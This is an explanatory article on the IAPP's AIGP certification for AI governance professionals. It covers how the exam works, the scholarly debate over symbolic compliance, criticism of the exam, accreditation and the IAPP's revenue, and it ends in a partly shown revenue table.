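# The debate over professionalizing AI governance through the IAPP's AIGP certification

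## What is the IAPP model, and what does the AIGP certify?

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a US not-for-profit membership association that sells training, certification and events. It was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It counts more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and over 160 local chapters, and calls itself "policy neutral". Its leaders come largely from companies and law firms. Barbara Cosgrove, chief privacy and digital trust officer at the software company Workday, chairs the board for 2026, and the IAPP also named a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie and the head of privacy legal at OpenAI to its leadership.

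For most of its history the association dealt with privacy. Since 2023 it has applied the same approach to AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and checks by which an organization controls the AI it builds, buys or uses. It does this mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification, which individuals earn by passing a multiple-choice exam.

### Certification, licensing and accreditation

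The IAPP describes its aim as professionalization, which means giving an occupation shared training, credentials, standards of conduct and membership bodies. Law went through that process long ago, and the example of a US lawyer who specializes in privacy illustrates how the related terms differ.

A lawyer generally needs a state license to practice law legally, and the state can revoke it for misconduct. The IAPP's Privacy Law Specialist designation is a certification. It shows that a lawyer has met the IAPP's requirements, but lawyers can practice privacy law without it. Accreditation applies to the organization that does the certifying. The American Bar Association accredits the IAPP to certify lawyers in privacy law, and some holders may then advertise the specialty under their state's rules, according to the IAPP's handbook for exam candidates (2025).

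The AIGP is a certification, not a license, so people can legally work in AI governance without it. As of September 2025, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body that checks certifiers against an international standard, had accredited four of the IAPP's best-known privacy certifications but not the AIGP. The IAPP says it runs the AIGP under the same policies as the accredited certifications.

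AIGP holders sign a code of conduct. They promise to act with honesty and integrity, take on only work they are competent to do, keep learning, and not misuse the IAPP's name. The code contains no explicit duty to the public and no duty to report an employer's wrongdoing. The IAPP can revoke a certificate for misconduct, but this penalty is much lighter than disbarment because the person loses the right to use the title but can keep the job.

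### How the model works

The model begins with a body of knowledge, a list of the topics that a board of practitioners considers critical to the field. The IAPP then sells training and an exam on those topics. According to the IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, accreditation rules require different groups of experts to write the training and the exam, so instructors know which topics the exam covers but never see the questions.

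People who pass have to keep studying to keep the certificate. Many outside activities count toward the required hours, as do IAPP conferences, courses and chapter meetings, which draw holders into the membership community. The final step is recognition, which the association can encourage but can't produce by itself, because it depends on employers asking for the certificate or lawmakers requiring organizations to employ qualified people.

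EU privacy law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the duty covers public authorities and companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records. Article 37 requires the officer to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice but does not specify an exam, so organizations had to fill the post without an official test of candidates' expertise.

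The IAPP's certificates in European data protection law and privacy management offered one kind of evidence. In Brazil, the association went further and named a credential after the post itself, the Certified Data Protection Officer/Brasil, which is based on the country's data protection law.

The GDPR was only one cause of the profession's growth. In a report for its 25th anniversary, the IAPP says that new laws, the internet, smartphones and the collapse of transatlantic data-transfer agreements all helped turn privacy from a niche compliance task into a core business function. There is less evidence on how employers see the certificates. In *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification*, published by the IAPP's own news service, White quotes one satisfied holder, a privacy manager at the medical-device company Medtronic, who says that employers "highly value" them.

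AI has no full counterpart to the data protection officer. The IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* cites a US executive order that requires federal agencies to name officials responsible for AI and to train staff. It also cites drafts of the EU AI Act, which would have required people overseeing high-risk systems to have suitable competence, training and authority. The final Act kept that requirement but does not require companies in general to appoint an AI officer. So far, the AIGP has less legal pressure behind it than the privacy certificates do.

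### From the first outline to version 2.1

The IAPP opened its AI Governance Center in 2023. To lead it, the association hired Ashley Casovan, who had run the Responsible AI Institute and earlier worked on data policy for the Canadian government, according to the IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional*.

The center's first major product was the AIGP Body of Knowledge, the document that lists what the exam tests. The original version had six parts. Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, told its news service that the team had so many volunteers it could build the document "much more quickly than we normally would". IBM staff commented on drafts. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who edited the training curriculum, said privacy staff were a sensible starting point because organizations were already giving them AI projects, and because the risks of AI models overlap enough with data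 protection to give them a base to build on.

The IAPP also developed the training course quickly, in 17 weeks, while its other programs typically take a year. On 5 March 2024 the IAPP (2024) announced the exam, which would go on sale on 2 April and be held in person for the first time on 4 April at its Global Privacy Summit. It reported that more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, a figure that does not show how many earned the certification.

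This speed reversed the usual order of work. According to the IAPP's handbook, bodies of knowledge come from large surveys of qualified professionals. When the IAPP announced the first AIGP outline, it credited invited experts and volunteers and did not mention a survey. In 2023 there were probably few established AI governance professionals to survey.

The AIGP handbook that took effect in April 2024 referred to seven domains, while the current outline has four. The IAPP now revises the outline yearly, and its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* told candidates that the association typically changes about 10–15% of each version of the exam. Version 2.0.1, the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), took effect on 3 February 2025. Version 2.1 followed on 2 February 2026 with modest changes. According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page, it extends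 the legal material from the EU AI Act to other AI laws passed since, refers to AI "systems" as well as models, and adds some examples.

### Taking the exam and keeping the certificate

Anyone can take the AIGP exam, since the IAPP's handbook sets no education or experience prerequisites (IAPP, 2024). By contrast, the IAPP's Fellow of Information Privacy designation requires three years of work experience, at least half of it on privacy, and three peer references.

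The exam costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for nonmembers, according to the IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page in July 2026. Candidates get 2.75 hours, plus a 15-minute break, to answer 100 questions, of which 85 count toward the score. They can take the exam at a test center or at home under remote supervision. Those who fail can retake it at a discount after seven days.

The IAPP reports results on a scale from 100 to 500, with 300 as the pass mark. A board of experts uses trial results and statistical analysis to decide how many questions a competent candidate should answer correctly, and the IAPP assigns that number a score of 300, so passing does not mean getting 60% of the answers right. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, so someone who already knows the field could prepare in a working week.

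A certificate lasts two years. To renew it, holders need 20 continuing education credits and either a $250 maintenance fee or IAPP membership, which costs $295 a year. The study guide says the 20 credits are required annually, but this looks like a mistake, since the exam page and the education policy both require 20 per two-year term. Under that policy (IAPP, 2025), an hour at a conference earns one credit, an IAPP training course earns 13, and 40 pages of reading earn one, up to five. The 2024 AIGP handbook also gave credit for practical work such as auditing AI systems or red-teaming them (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The 2025 policy has no such category.

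The IAPP audits a random selection of credit claims every month and permanently revokes the certificates of people who claim credit for activities they did not take part in. It first suspends holders who fall short on credits. If they do not make up the shortfall during the next term, they lose the certificate and must retake the exam.

It is unclear how many people hold the AIGP. The IAPP says that more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certifications, and it has awarded 100,000 certificates in all, but neither total gives a separate figure for the AIGP. The second total is larger partly because many people hold several certifications. The Medtronic manager who received the 100,000th certificate holds five.

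### What the questions cover

The version 2.1 blueprint, the part of the Body of Knowledge that allots questions to topics, divides the exam as follows.

| Domain | Questions | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | What AI is and why it needs governing; company expectations, policies and procedures |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy law and other existing law; AI-specific laws; industry standards and tools |
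| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design; training and testing data; release, monitoring and maintenance |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Deciding whether to deploy; assessing the system; controlling its use |

The midpoints of the four ranges add up to 85, the number of scored questions. By those midpoints, about a quarter of the exam covers laws and standards, and a little over half covers building and using AI systems. That is less law than one might expect in a privacy association's exam.

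The IAPP states that most questions test at two levels, remember/understand and apply/analyze. The labels come from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that teachers use to write exams. At the remember/understand level, a candidate recognizes a fact or definition. One official sample question asks when an AI system counts as explainable, and the answer is when people can understand its input, output and functioning. At the apply/analyze level, the candidate applies such knowledge to a case. A question might describe a bank whose loan-scoring model has begun rejecting far more applicants since a data supplier changed its format, and ask which check the bank should run first.

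The two highest levels of Bloom's taxonomy are evaluate and create. In AI governance, evaluating would include judging whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough, and creating would include writing an impact assessment from scratch. A multiple-choice exam can test the first only in a simplified form and can hardly test the second.

### Who does AI governance work?

On 30 September 2026, three years after publishing the first Body of Knowledge, the IAPP released a classification of AI governance jobs. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Casovan presents it as a common language for the field and a baseline for the IAPP's own training.

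Casovan's team drew on the IAPP's job and salary surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on outside research, including work by the UK government and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Between January and July 2026, it also collected public job profiles from several regions and industries that explicitly called for AI governance work. The team identified eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance (measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is). It then wrote up the roles using a template from the EU cybersecurity agency, with separate parts for executives and other professionals.

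Casovan reports that AI governance work is spread across many roles, and that product, legal, engineering and policy teams all take part, often with overlapping duties. The *AI Governance Profession Report infographic* (2025) shows similar results from an earlier IAPP survey. Respondents named ten functions with additional responsibility for AI governance, from privacy and legal to audit and vendor management, and more than half of organizations named each of the top four. SFIA, which maintains an international framework of digital skills, also treats AI governance as a set of responsibilities that engineers, managers and independent reviewers share.

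Casovan's account of the method does not give the number of job profiles, and a search for profiles that mention AI governance will miss people who do the work under another name. The finding is still plausible, and it suggests that a single exam like the AIGP can't certify competence in eight types of work. The exam can certify a shared base of knowledge, which is useful to a lawyer who has to talk to engineers or an engineer who has to answer to a risk committee.

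People disagree about whether that base is worth having. One dispute is about accountability, and whether companies with trained staff make different decisions about AI or only complete the required documents, a failing known as checkbox compliance. Another is about the worth of the certificate, since the association that defines the field also sells the course and the exam. The third is about frontier risk, the severe dangers that the most capable AI models may pose, and whether training built around corporate risk management prepares anyone to deal with them.

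## Do trained practitioners make companies more accountable?

In *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, the IAPP argues that rules are "reduced to just words" without staff to apply them. It bases its case for training AI governance staff on its experience with the GDPR. It recalls that demand for privacy staff grew exponentially once regulators began requiring organizations to designate qualified people, and that companies were still catching up long after the law took effect. It estimates that the world is still short of tens of thousands of privacy professionals. It expects AI governance to need hundreds of thousands "in short order", and argues that waiting for new laws before training them would delay protections that people need now.

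Besides its claims about the supply of staff, the association argues that an established profession spreads trustworthy practices across industries and responds to new risks "more nimbly" than regulation and enforcement can alone.

It is fairly easy to show a staff shortage from unfilled jobs and missed deadlines, but much harder to show that filling those jobs protects anyone. A new hire might get a harmful product changed, or might only write its documentation. The claim that certification can adapt faster than law is plausible, since legislatures rarely amend a statute as often as the IAPP updates the AIGP outline. But an update changes what the IAPP teaches, and companies may not act on it.

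### What powerful privacy officers changed

The best scholarly support for the claims about results comes from *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, professors at the University of California, Berkeley. They interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, as well as engineers at the same firms, regulators and other practitioners. They told Daniel Solove, a law professor who also sells privacy training, that they had conducted more than 100 interviews.

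They found the most influential privacy officers at leading US and German firms. These officers had access to the board and senior managers, and they brought the concerns of regulators, advocates and peers outside the firm into company decisions. Staff with privacy expertise worked inside the business units, so privacy questions came up while engineers were still designing a product. Firms in France and Spain more often described privacy work as a box-checking exercise, and British privacy leads came from lower levels of management.

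The book opens with Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information about the identity of the journalist Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Several years later, it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan say the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and resources and had started a human rights program. Yahoo had also been through a congressional hearing, lawsuits and public condemnation, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the staff and how much from the scandal.

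Germany is a better test of what a legal mandate can do. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, explain that German law had long required firms to employ data protection officers and guaranteed their independence. Yet the officers said their role had gained its full power only in recent years. They credited higher fines, the bad publicity that came with them, and new data breach laws in a growing number of countries. These changes gave more leverage to the officers, consumer groups, and works councils, which represent employees.

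This research supports a narrower claim than the IAPP's. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others recognized as leaders, and much of the evidence is those officers' accounts of their own work. The research describes practices inside firms and does not measure harm to customers. Because it covers senior people with a lot of influence, it offers little evidence of what a certificate would do for a junior analyst.

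Bamberger and Mulligan credit the IAPP as one of the professional networks that supported the rise of high-status privacy officers. The association welcomed their conclusions. They were keynote speakers at its 2016 summit and won its Leadership Award that year, according to the IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016). Mulligan told the audience that earlier debates about privacy law had "missed you".

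### How compliance becomes symbolic

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar question in US civil rights law. In *Working Law* (2016), she asked why so much workplace inequality remained 50 years after the Civil Rights Act. She argued that companies had built visible compliance structures, such as diversity offices and complaint procedures, and that courts had come to accept these as compliance. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

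In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), law professor Ari Waldman applied her theory to privacy. He interviewed privacy staff, lawyers, engineers and software vendors, surveyed technology companies, and attended industry conferences and webinars, including the IAPP's. His 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, during which he also observed how companies design products. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, counts 125 interviews.

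The process begins with a law that sets a vague goal or requires a procedure. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work without defining it. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims. They had to show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the company's procedures. This defense gave employers a strong reason to have procedures. The GDPR requires companies to assess risky uses of data but lets them decide much of the method.

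Compliance staff have to decide what the law requires of their employer, and they tend to describe the law as a risk to the company. An impact assessment should identify dangers to the people whose data a company uses. Waldman's interviewees knew this, but a deputy general counsel said many of the programs he had seen dealt more with fines, lawsuits and bad publicity than with these dangers.

The company then creates policies, training courses and checklists to manage that risk. Some work well, but others stop influencing decisions. A former Google employee, for example, recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." As professionals share their methods at conferences and vendors sell ready-made templates, companies start to look alike.

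After that, people apply the law day to day through these structures. An employee with a discrimination complaint takes it to a company office, which follows company procedures and answers to company lawyers. Edelman called this managerialization. Bamberger and Mulligan use the same word approvingly to describe the spread of privacy expertise through a firm's business units.

People outside the company may also take the structures as proof that they are protected. Waldman cites a survey in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information. Records can also discourage complaints. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals he interviewed agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us."

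Finally, judges and regulators defer to the structures. Edelman found that courts first mentioned them, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually accepted their mere presence as enough. Waldman thinks privacy law has gone only part of the way. His clearest example is an outside assessment of Google that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required after a 2011 settlement. The assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as evidence.

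The IAPP counts it as a strength that professionals can work out good practice before lawmakers and regulators act. But in Edelman and Waldman's theory, acting first is how companies get to decide what the law requires.

Waldman also criticizes the IAPP directly. He points to a report it published with the compliance company TrustArc, which ranked parts of the GDPR by how much risk a company would face for breaking them. He also cites IAPP webinars in which experts put managing risk to the company at the "heart" of data protection compliance, and says that its conferences help checklists spread. He discloses that the IAPP invited him to speak at its 2017 conference and paid for his travel.

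### Replies from scholars and practitioners

Solove partly disagrees with Waldman. In an interview with Waldman about the book, Solove writes that many privacy laws and programs are generally good, though he accepts that they have significant shortcomings. Ohm reads the book as a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions.

Practitioners mostly described conflicting pressures. A former chief privacy officer in Chicago told Waldman that people in that job "serve two masters", the regulators and their bosses, and that a chief executive could sideline an officer who pushed too hard. Others wanted lawmakers to write more specific rules so that they could tell executives the company had no choice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Career Choice in the AI Age* describes burnout among privacy staff who constantly feel that their organization resists the work.

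The researchers may disagree partly because they talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan relied heavily on senior officers at firms with strong reputations. Waldman spent more time with engineers and ordinary privacy staff, and he found that some engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. Both accounts could be true of the same company. Neither study used a representative sample of firms, so they do not show how common symbolic compliance is.

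The deeper disagreement is over whether companies can fix the problem from inside. In 2020 Waldman still suggested changes they could make, such as judging managers by whether a new product collects less data. By 2021 he saw no way for a program run by a company's own employees to hold the company accountable, and he wanted regulators to have access to internal documents and impose tough penalties. Bamberger and Mulligan also think outside pressure matters, but mainly because it strengthens the people inside.

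### One hiring tool, two assessments

In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants to buy an AI tool that scores job applications and passes the best ones to recruiters. Company policy requires an impact assessment before launch, so the project manager fills in a form. The manager answers that the vendor has tested the tool for bias, because the vendor said so, and that a human will make the final decision, because recruiters will choose among the applications they receive. The governance team checks that every question has an answer and files the form, and the retailer launches the tool. If a rejected applicant sues, the retailer can show the court the completed form.

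Waldman told Solove that he saw even thinner privacy impact assessments at two companies, where staff had reduced them to a small chart on engineers' desks. One of the companies told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box, meaning that their work posed no privacy risk.

Now suppose the retailer gives the assessment to a trained reviewer, who has the vendor run the tool on 1,000 past applicants, half of them women. The tool shortlists 100 of the 500 men (20%) and 60 of the 500 women (12%), so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The reviewer finds that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which penalizes people who took time off to raise children. Recruiters can't correct this, because they never see the applications the tool rejects.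 The reviewer recommends delaying the launch until the vendor fixes the problem and repeats the test.

A trained reviewer is more likely to ask for separate results for each group, doubt a vendor's assurance, and notice that a human at the end of the process may have little to decide.

But the head of recruiting has 8,000 applications waiting and wants the tool on Monday. If the reviewer can only advise, recruiting can go ahead anyway. To stop the launch, the reviewer needs a company rule that requires approval, or a way to take the dispute to someone who can overrule recruiting. The reviewer also needs access to the vendor's test results and some confidence of not being fired for objecting. And the retailer needs a reason to keep these rules when they cost it money, such as the prospect of a fine.

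### Authority and independence

An AIGP certificate provides none of those powers, but Article 38 of the GDPR gives some of them to data protection officers. The employer must involve the officer in all data protection issues and provide the resources for the job. It may not tell the officer how to carry out the role's tasks, or dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

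The retailer could not lawfully dismiss its data protection officer for objecting to the hiring tool, but the officer has no veto, so management could still launch it. If the assessment showed a high risk to people's rights that the retailer could not reduce, the GDPR would require the retailer to consult the regulator before launching.

Many companies now ask privacy staff to govern AI as well, which may weaken their independence. CMS, an international law firm, warns that the two roles can conflict. Privacy law favors collecting as little data as possible, while a team trying to make an AI system more trustworthy may want a larger dataset. A privacy officer who helped decide how much data to use would then have to judge that decision.

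More independence can also reduce a reviewer's access to projects. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger report that privacy officers in US federal agencies said impact assessments work best when the officer joins a project early and has the trust of its staff. One said that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". A reviewer whom colleagues see as an inspector may hear about the hiring tool only after the company has signed the contract.

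In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023), the University College Dublin computer scientists NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur propose going much further than the GDPR. A licensed "AI Architect" would have to sign off on certain AI systems during development and deployment. Architects' professional duties would take precedence over their employers' wishes, and the law would protect architects from dismissal for carrying out those duties. A regulator could discipline architects, and a court could strike them off the register. People harmed by an architect's negligence could sue, with insurance available to pay the damages.

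| | AIGP holder | Data protection officer under the GDPR | Proposed AI Architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require the role? | No | Yes, for many organizations | Yes, for certain AI systems |
| Power over a launch | None from the certificate | Advises and monitors | Must sign off |
| Protection from dismissal | None from the certificate | Yes, for performing the role's tasks | Yes, for carrying out professional duties |
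| Main penalty for misconduct | Loss of the certificate | Ordinary employment discipline; GDPR fines fall on the organization | Loss of the right to practice |

The case for the AI Architect rests largely on analogy with medicine, law and engineering. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must carry professional insurance, all of them in work that can damage people's health, safety or rights. They argue that AI can do the same kinds of damage. They suggest starting with government purchases and checking whether systems with an architect lead to fewer human rights breaches.

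There are reasons to doubt that licensing practitioners would make companies more accountable. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that Canada protects the title of software engineer but has had trouble regulating the work, because it overlaps with ordinary software development. They also use in-house solicitors as a model of professional duty within a company. But Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen, whom Waldman cites, found that in-house lawyers routinely used their expertise to advance their employers' financial interests. A license gives practitioners grounds to refuse an employer, but like Germany's data protection officers, they may still need outside pressure before they can use those grounds.

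### What the IAPP's survey shows

The IAPP has also gathered data on AI governance staff. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey from spring 2024 with case studies of seven private companies. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered the survey, which included 25 questions on AI governance. The IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so both publishers gain if companies decide they need more governance.

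The results give some support to the claim of a shortage. Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months, and 23.5% named finding qualified AI professionals as a challenge. On average, organizations expected to assign 9.8 more people to the work. But only 8% were recruiting, according to the IAPP's summary. Companies may have planned to reassign existing employees, or they may have wanted more staff without being ready to pay for them.

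The evidence on results is much weaker. Sentinella and colleagues say their data suggest that hiring and empowering senior governance staff leads to fewer problems with using AI. A single survey can show that the two go together, but companies with more money or simpler AI systems might have both senior governance staff and fewer problems. The report also finds that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU AI Act where the privacy team led AI governance, compared with 52% overall. The survey took place months before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so respondents were only predicting their compliance.

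Confidence can be misplaced even when a law is in force. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examines more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store after the EU's top court in 2020 struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States. It finds that companies' privacy policies did not match where their apps sent data, and warns that research based on companies' own reports may understate violations.

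The IAPP's survey relies on such reports, and Bamberger, Mulligan and Waldman relied mainly on interviews and observation. None of them tested whether companies with certified staff had fewer breaches or violations, or harmed fewer people, than similar companies without certified staff.

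## What does the certificate show about its holder, and do commercial interests distort it?

Donna Gallaher had more than 20 years of experience in cybersecurity and two of the IAPP's privacy certificates when she failed the AIGP exam twice. In *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, she blames the exam, which she says rewards "utopian" answers over the decisions businesses make and favors people with legal training. She also says failed candidates never learn why their answers were wrong and have no meaningful way to appeal.

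Gallaher wants the IAPP to teach Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses risk as an expected loss in dollars. She co-chairs the Atlanta chapter of the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method and published her article. SAFE, which sells FAIR-based software, published a longer version, *From Subjective to Defensible* (2025). She therefore has a professional interest in the change she recommends. The IAPP does not seem to have replied publicly. Gallaher says it essentially told her in private to pay for another attempt.

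### Is the exam too cautious?

Gallaher's main example is a practice question in which a team testing an AI system finds it biased against a demographic group, but within the project's preset limits. One answer is to roll the system out to other areas while paying for an investigation into the cause. Another is to bring stakeholders together to reassess the model and the limits before going further. Gallaher says companies would choose the first "99% of the time", and that the second is "apparently" the exam's correct answer.

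She does not say who wrote the practice question. It is hard to check whether the real exam is similar, because under the IAPP's *Certification Candidate Handbook* (2025), candidates promise not to discuss the exam's content with anyone.

The better answer depends on what the limits measured. Suppose the retailer with the hiring tool had set a limit only on overall accuracy. The tool could pass while shortlisting women at 0.6 times the rate for men, and reconsidering the limit would be sensible. But if the retailer had required that ratio to be at least 0.8 and the tool scored 0.85, launching it and continuing to investigate would be easier to defend. Without that information, the question has no clear best answer. Gallaher also defends the launch on the condition that the company has dealt with the harm to individuals, but that condition is not part of the question as she describes it.

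FAIR would not settle the matter either. It multiplies how often a loss is likely to happen by how much it would cost. Gallaher applies it to a biased hiring system and notes that the employer's liability might be small if rejected applicants are unlikely to discover the bias or be able to sue. In an invented example, a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million settlement is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the system saves $400,000 a year, the calculation favors using it, but it doesn't count the applicants' own losses.

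Gallaher says committees should consider harm to individuals alongside the dollar figure for the company's losses, but that figure includes such harm only when it costs the company money. Waldman criticized privacy compliance for the same habit. Gallaher worries that certified staff will stop too much, but Waldman and Edelman worry that compliance staff stop too little, so changing the exam to satisfy her could worsen the problem they describe.

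### Lawyers, feedback and appeals

Gallaher cites as evidence of legal bias that many of the experts who contributed to the exam are lawyers and compliance staff. The IAPP's handbook partly supports her, since it describes boards of privacy professionals writing the bodies of knowledge. But only about a quarter of the AIGP's questions cover laws and standards. Pass rates for lawyers and engineers would be a better test of bias, but the IAPP's handbook and FAQs give no pass rates.

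She is right that candidates can't see which answers they got wrong. The IAPP says this keeps its questions secure. It does tell candidates what percentage they got right in each domain, which shows them what to study again. This would not help someone who knows the material but disagrees with the examiners' judgment.

Her complaint about appeals is stronger. The IAPP's *Appeals Policy* (2022) let candidates ask for a manual check of their score or a review of a question they thought was inaccurate. Its *Appeal Form* (2025), in force since August 2025, covers only "subjective" decisions against a candidate personally, such as revoking a certificate for misconduct. A failed exam does not obviously qualify. Candidates can file a complaint and appeal if the IAPP rejects it, but a decision may take up to four months. Gallaher does not date her exam attempts, so it is unclear which policy applied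 to her.

Appeals rules vary among other certifiers. GIAC certifies cybersecurity staff, and its *Formal Appeals Policy* also excludes failed exams and challenges to individual questions. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, is one of the IAPP's main competitors in AI certification. Its *Appeals Policy* allows exam appeals at the candidate's expense. The IAPP's current rule is not unusual, but the IAPP appears to have dropped a check that it used to offer.

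One experienced candidate's failure is weak evidence about the exam as a whole. Gallaher may have run into badly written questions, or her experience in cybersecurity may not have covered what the exam tests. A comparison of how well people who pass and people who fail do their work would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Can employers judge a certificate?

Without that evidence, an employer has to decide how much to trust the credential. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) studied this problem in *Going pro?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. They interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing AI systems, evaluating models, writing standards, or training and certifying others. Their subject was AI assurance, which is narrower than AI governance.

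Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organization. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and "it's hard to know which". If clients can't tell the difference, a certificate doesn't help them identify capable people.

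The certificate could count against its holder. People with a strong record in the field have little reason to take the exam. If mostly newcomers take it, employers may start to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. The AIGP may be vulnerable to this because it doesn't require experience.

Certificates also go out of date quickly as laws and AI systems change, especially for people who work on the most capable models. The exam changes by 10–15% each year, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of it could be new by the time a holder first renews an AIGP certificate. Holders renew with education credits, so they do not have to show that they know the new material.

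Groves and colleagues also worry that someone with a general certificate might be overconfident and approve an AI system for a bank or hospital without understanding the risks specific to that sector. They cite the AIGP training as an example of a scheme for a company's internal staff, and warn that such schemes may not be interchangeable with those for outside auditors. An internal reviewer needs to know how the organization manages risk, while an outside auditor has to verify the organization's claims independently. An AIGP certificate is therefore poor evidence that someone can audit another company's AI.

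Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, which people could add as their careers develop. Privacy staff already do something similar when they add a healthcare certificate to a basic IAPP one. The interviewees generally wanted governments or national accreditation bodies to support certification. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, organizations with other motives could capture the field. They also say that any scheme needs a way to punish malpractice, and two interviewees suggested that regulators do this.

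Employers would learn more from separate tracks than from a single general exam, though certifiers would also have more exams to sell. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees had competing interests, and 15 interviews can't show how widely others share these views.

### The British alternative

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: professional certification or registration for individuals, certification of processes such as bias audits, and accreditation of assurance firms. The government decided that professional certification had the most potential in the near term.

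Officials were wary of certifying processes because experts had not settled on best practice, and a quality mark might suggest agreement that did not exist. Certification could also be too slow and expensive for small firms. Accrediting firms would require technical standards to judge them against, and few existed yet.

Certifying individuals has a similar problem, since someone has to decide what they should know. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, so it planned a consortium to define the necessary skills first. Certification might then start with AI auditing. The IAPP, by contrast, sold the AIGP exam for more than two years before it published its classification of AI governance jobs.

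The government also found that the quality of existing AI assurance certifications was hard to judge. None came from an organization accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body. The government named the IAPP's certificate among schemes that may teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but said there was still no clear route into the job.

The consortium launched in June 2026. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds a registration process to that list.

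A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* described this work as under way, so no official certificate yet existed to compare with the AIGP. Official involvement has not removed commercial interests either, since BCS offers its own certificate in building AI ethically and techUK represents companies that sell and buy AI.

### Does the AIGP have accreditation?

The AIGP still appears to have no accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. In September 2026 the IAPP still listed only four of its certifications as accredited under that standard, all of them in privacy. The IAPP says it runs the AIGP to the same standard, which may be true, but no accreditor has confirmed it.

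AI certifications can get this accreditation. TRECCERT, a competing certifier, says the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited its certifications for individuals in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. TRECCERT says accreditation requires an exam based on a valid job analysis, impartial procedures, and continuing checks on certificate holders.

Accreditation would reassure employers about how the IAPP tests people, but they would still have to decide whether the content is useful. For example, an auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing "the littlest amount" or "an enormous amount". Someone could pass a well-run exam on that standard and still know little about whether an AI system is safe.

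### What the IAPP earns

The IAPP is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but US tax law treats it as a business league, a category for associations that promote their members' line of business. Its income depends heavily on what it sells, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*.

| Year | Total revenue ($ million) | Program services ($ million) | Context |
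|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19.6 | 14.5 | EU adopts the GDPR |
| 2018 | 42.5 | 41.3 | GDPR starts to apply |
| 2019 | 62.5 | 49.1 | First full year of the GDPR |
| 2020 | 40.0 | 29.2 | Pandemic |
| 2022 | 58.3 | 53.6 | Last full year before the AI Governance Center |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 59.3 | First AIGP outline |
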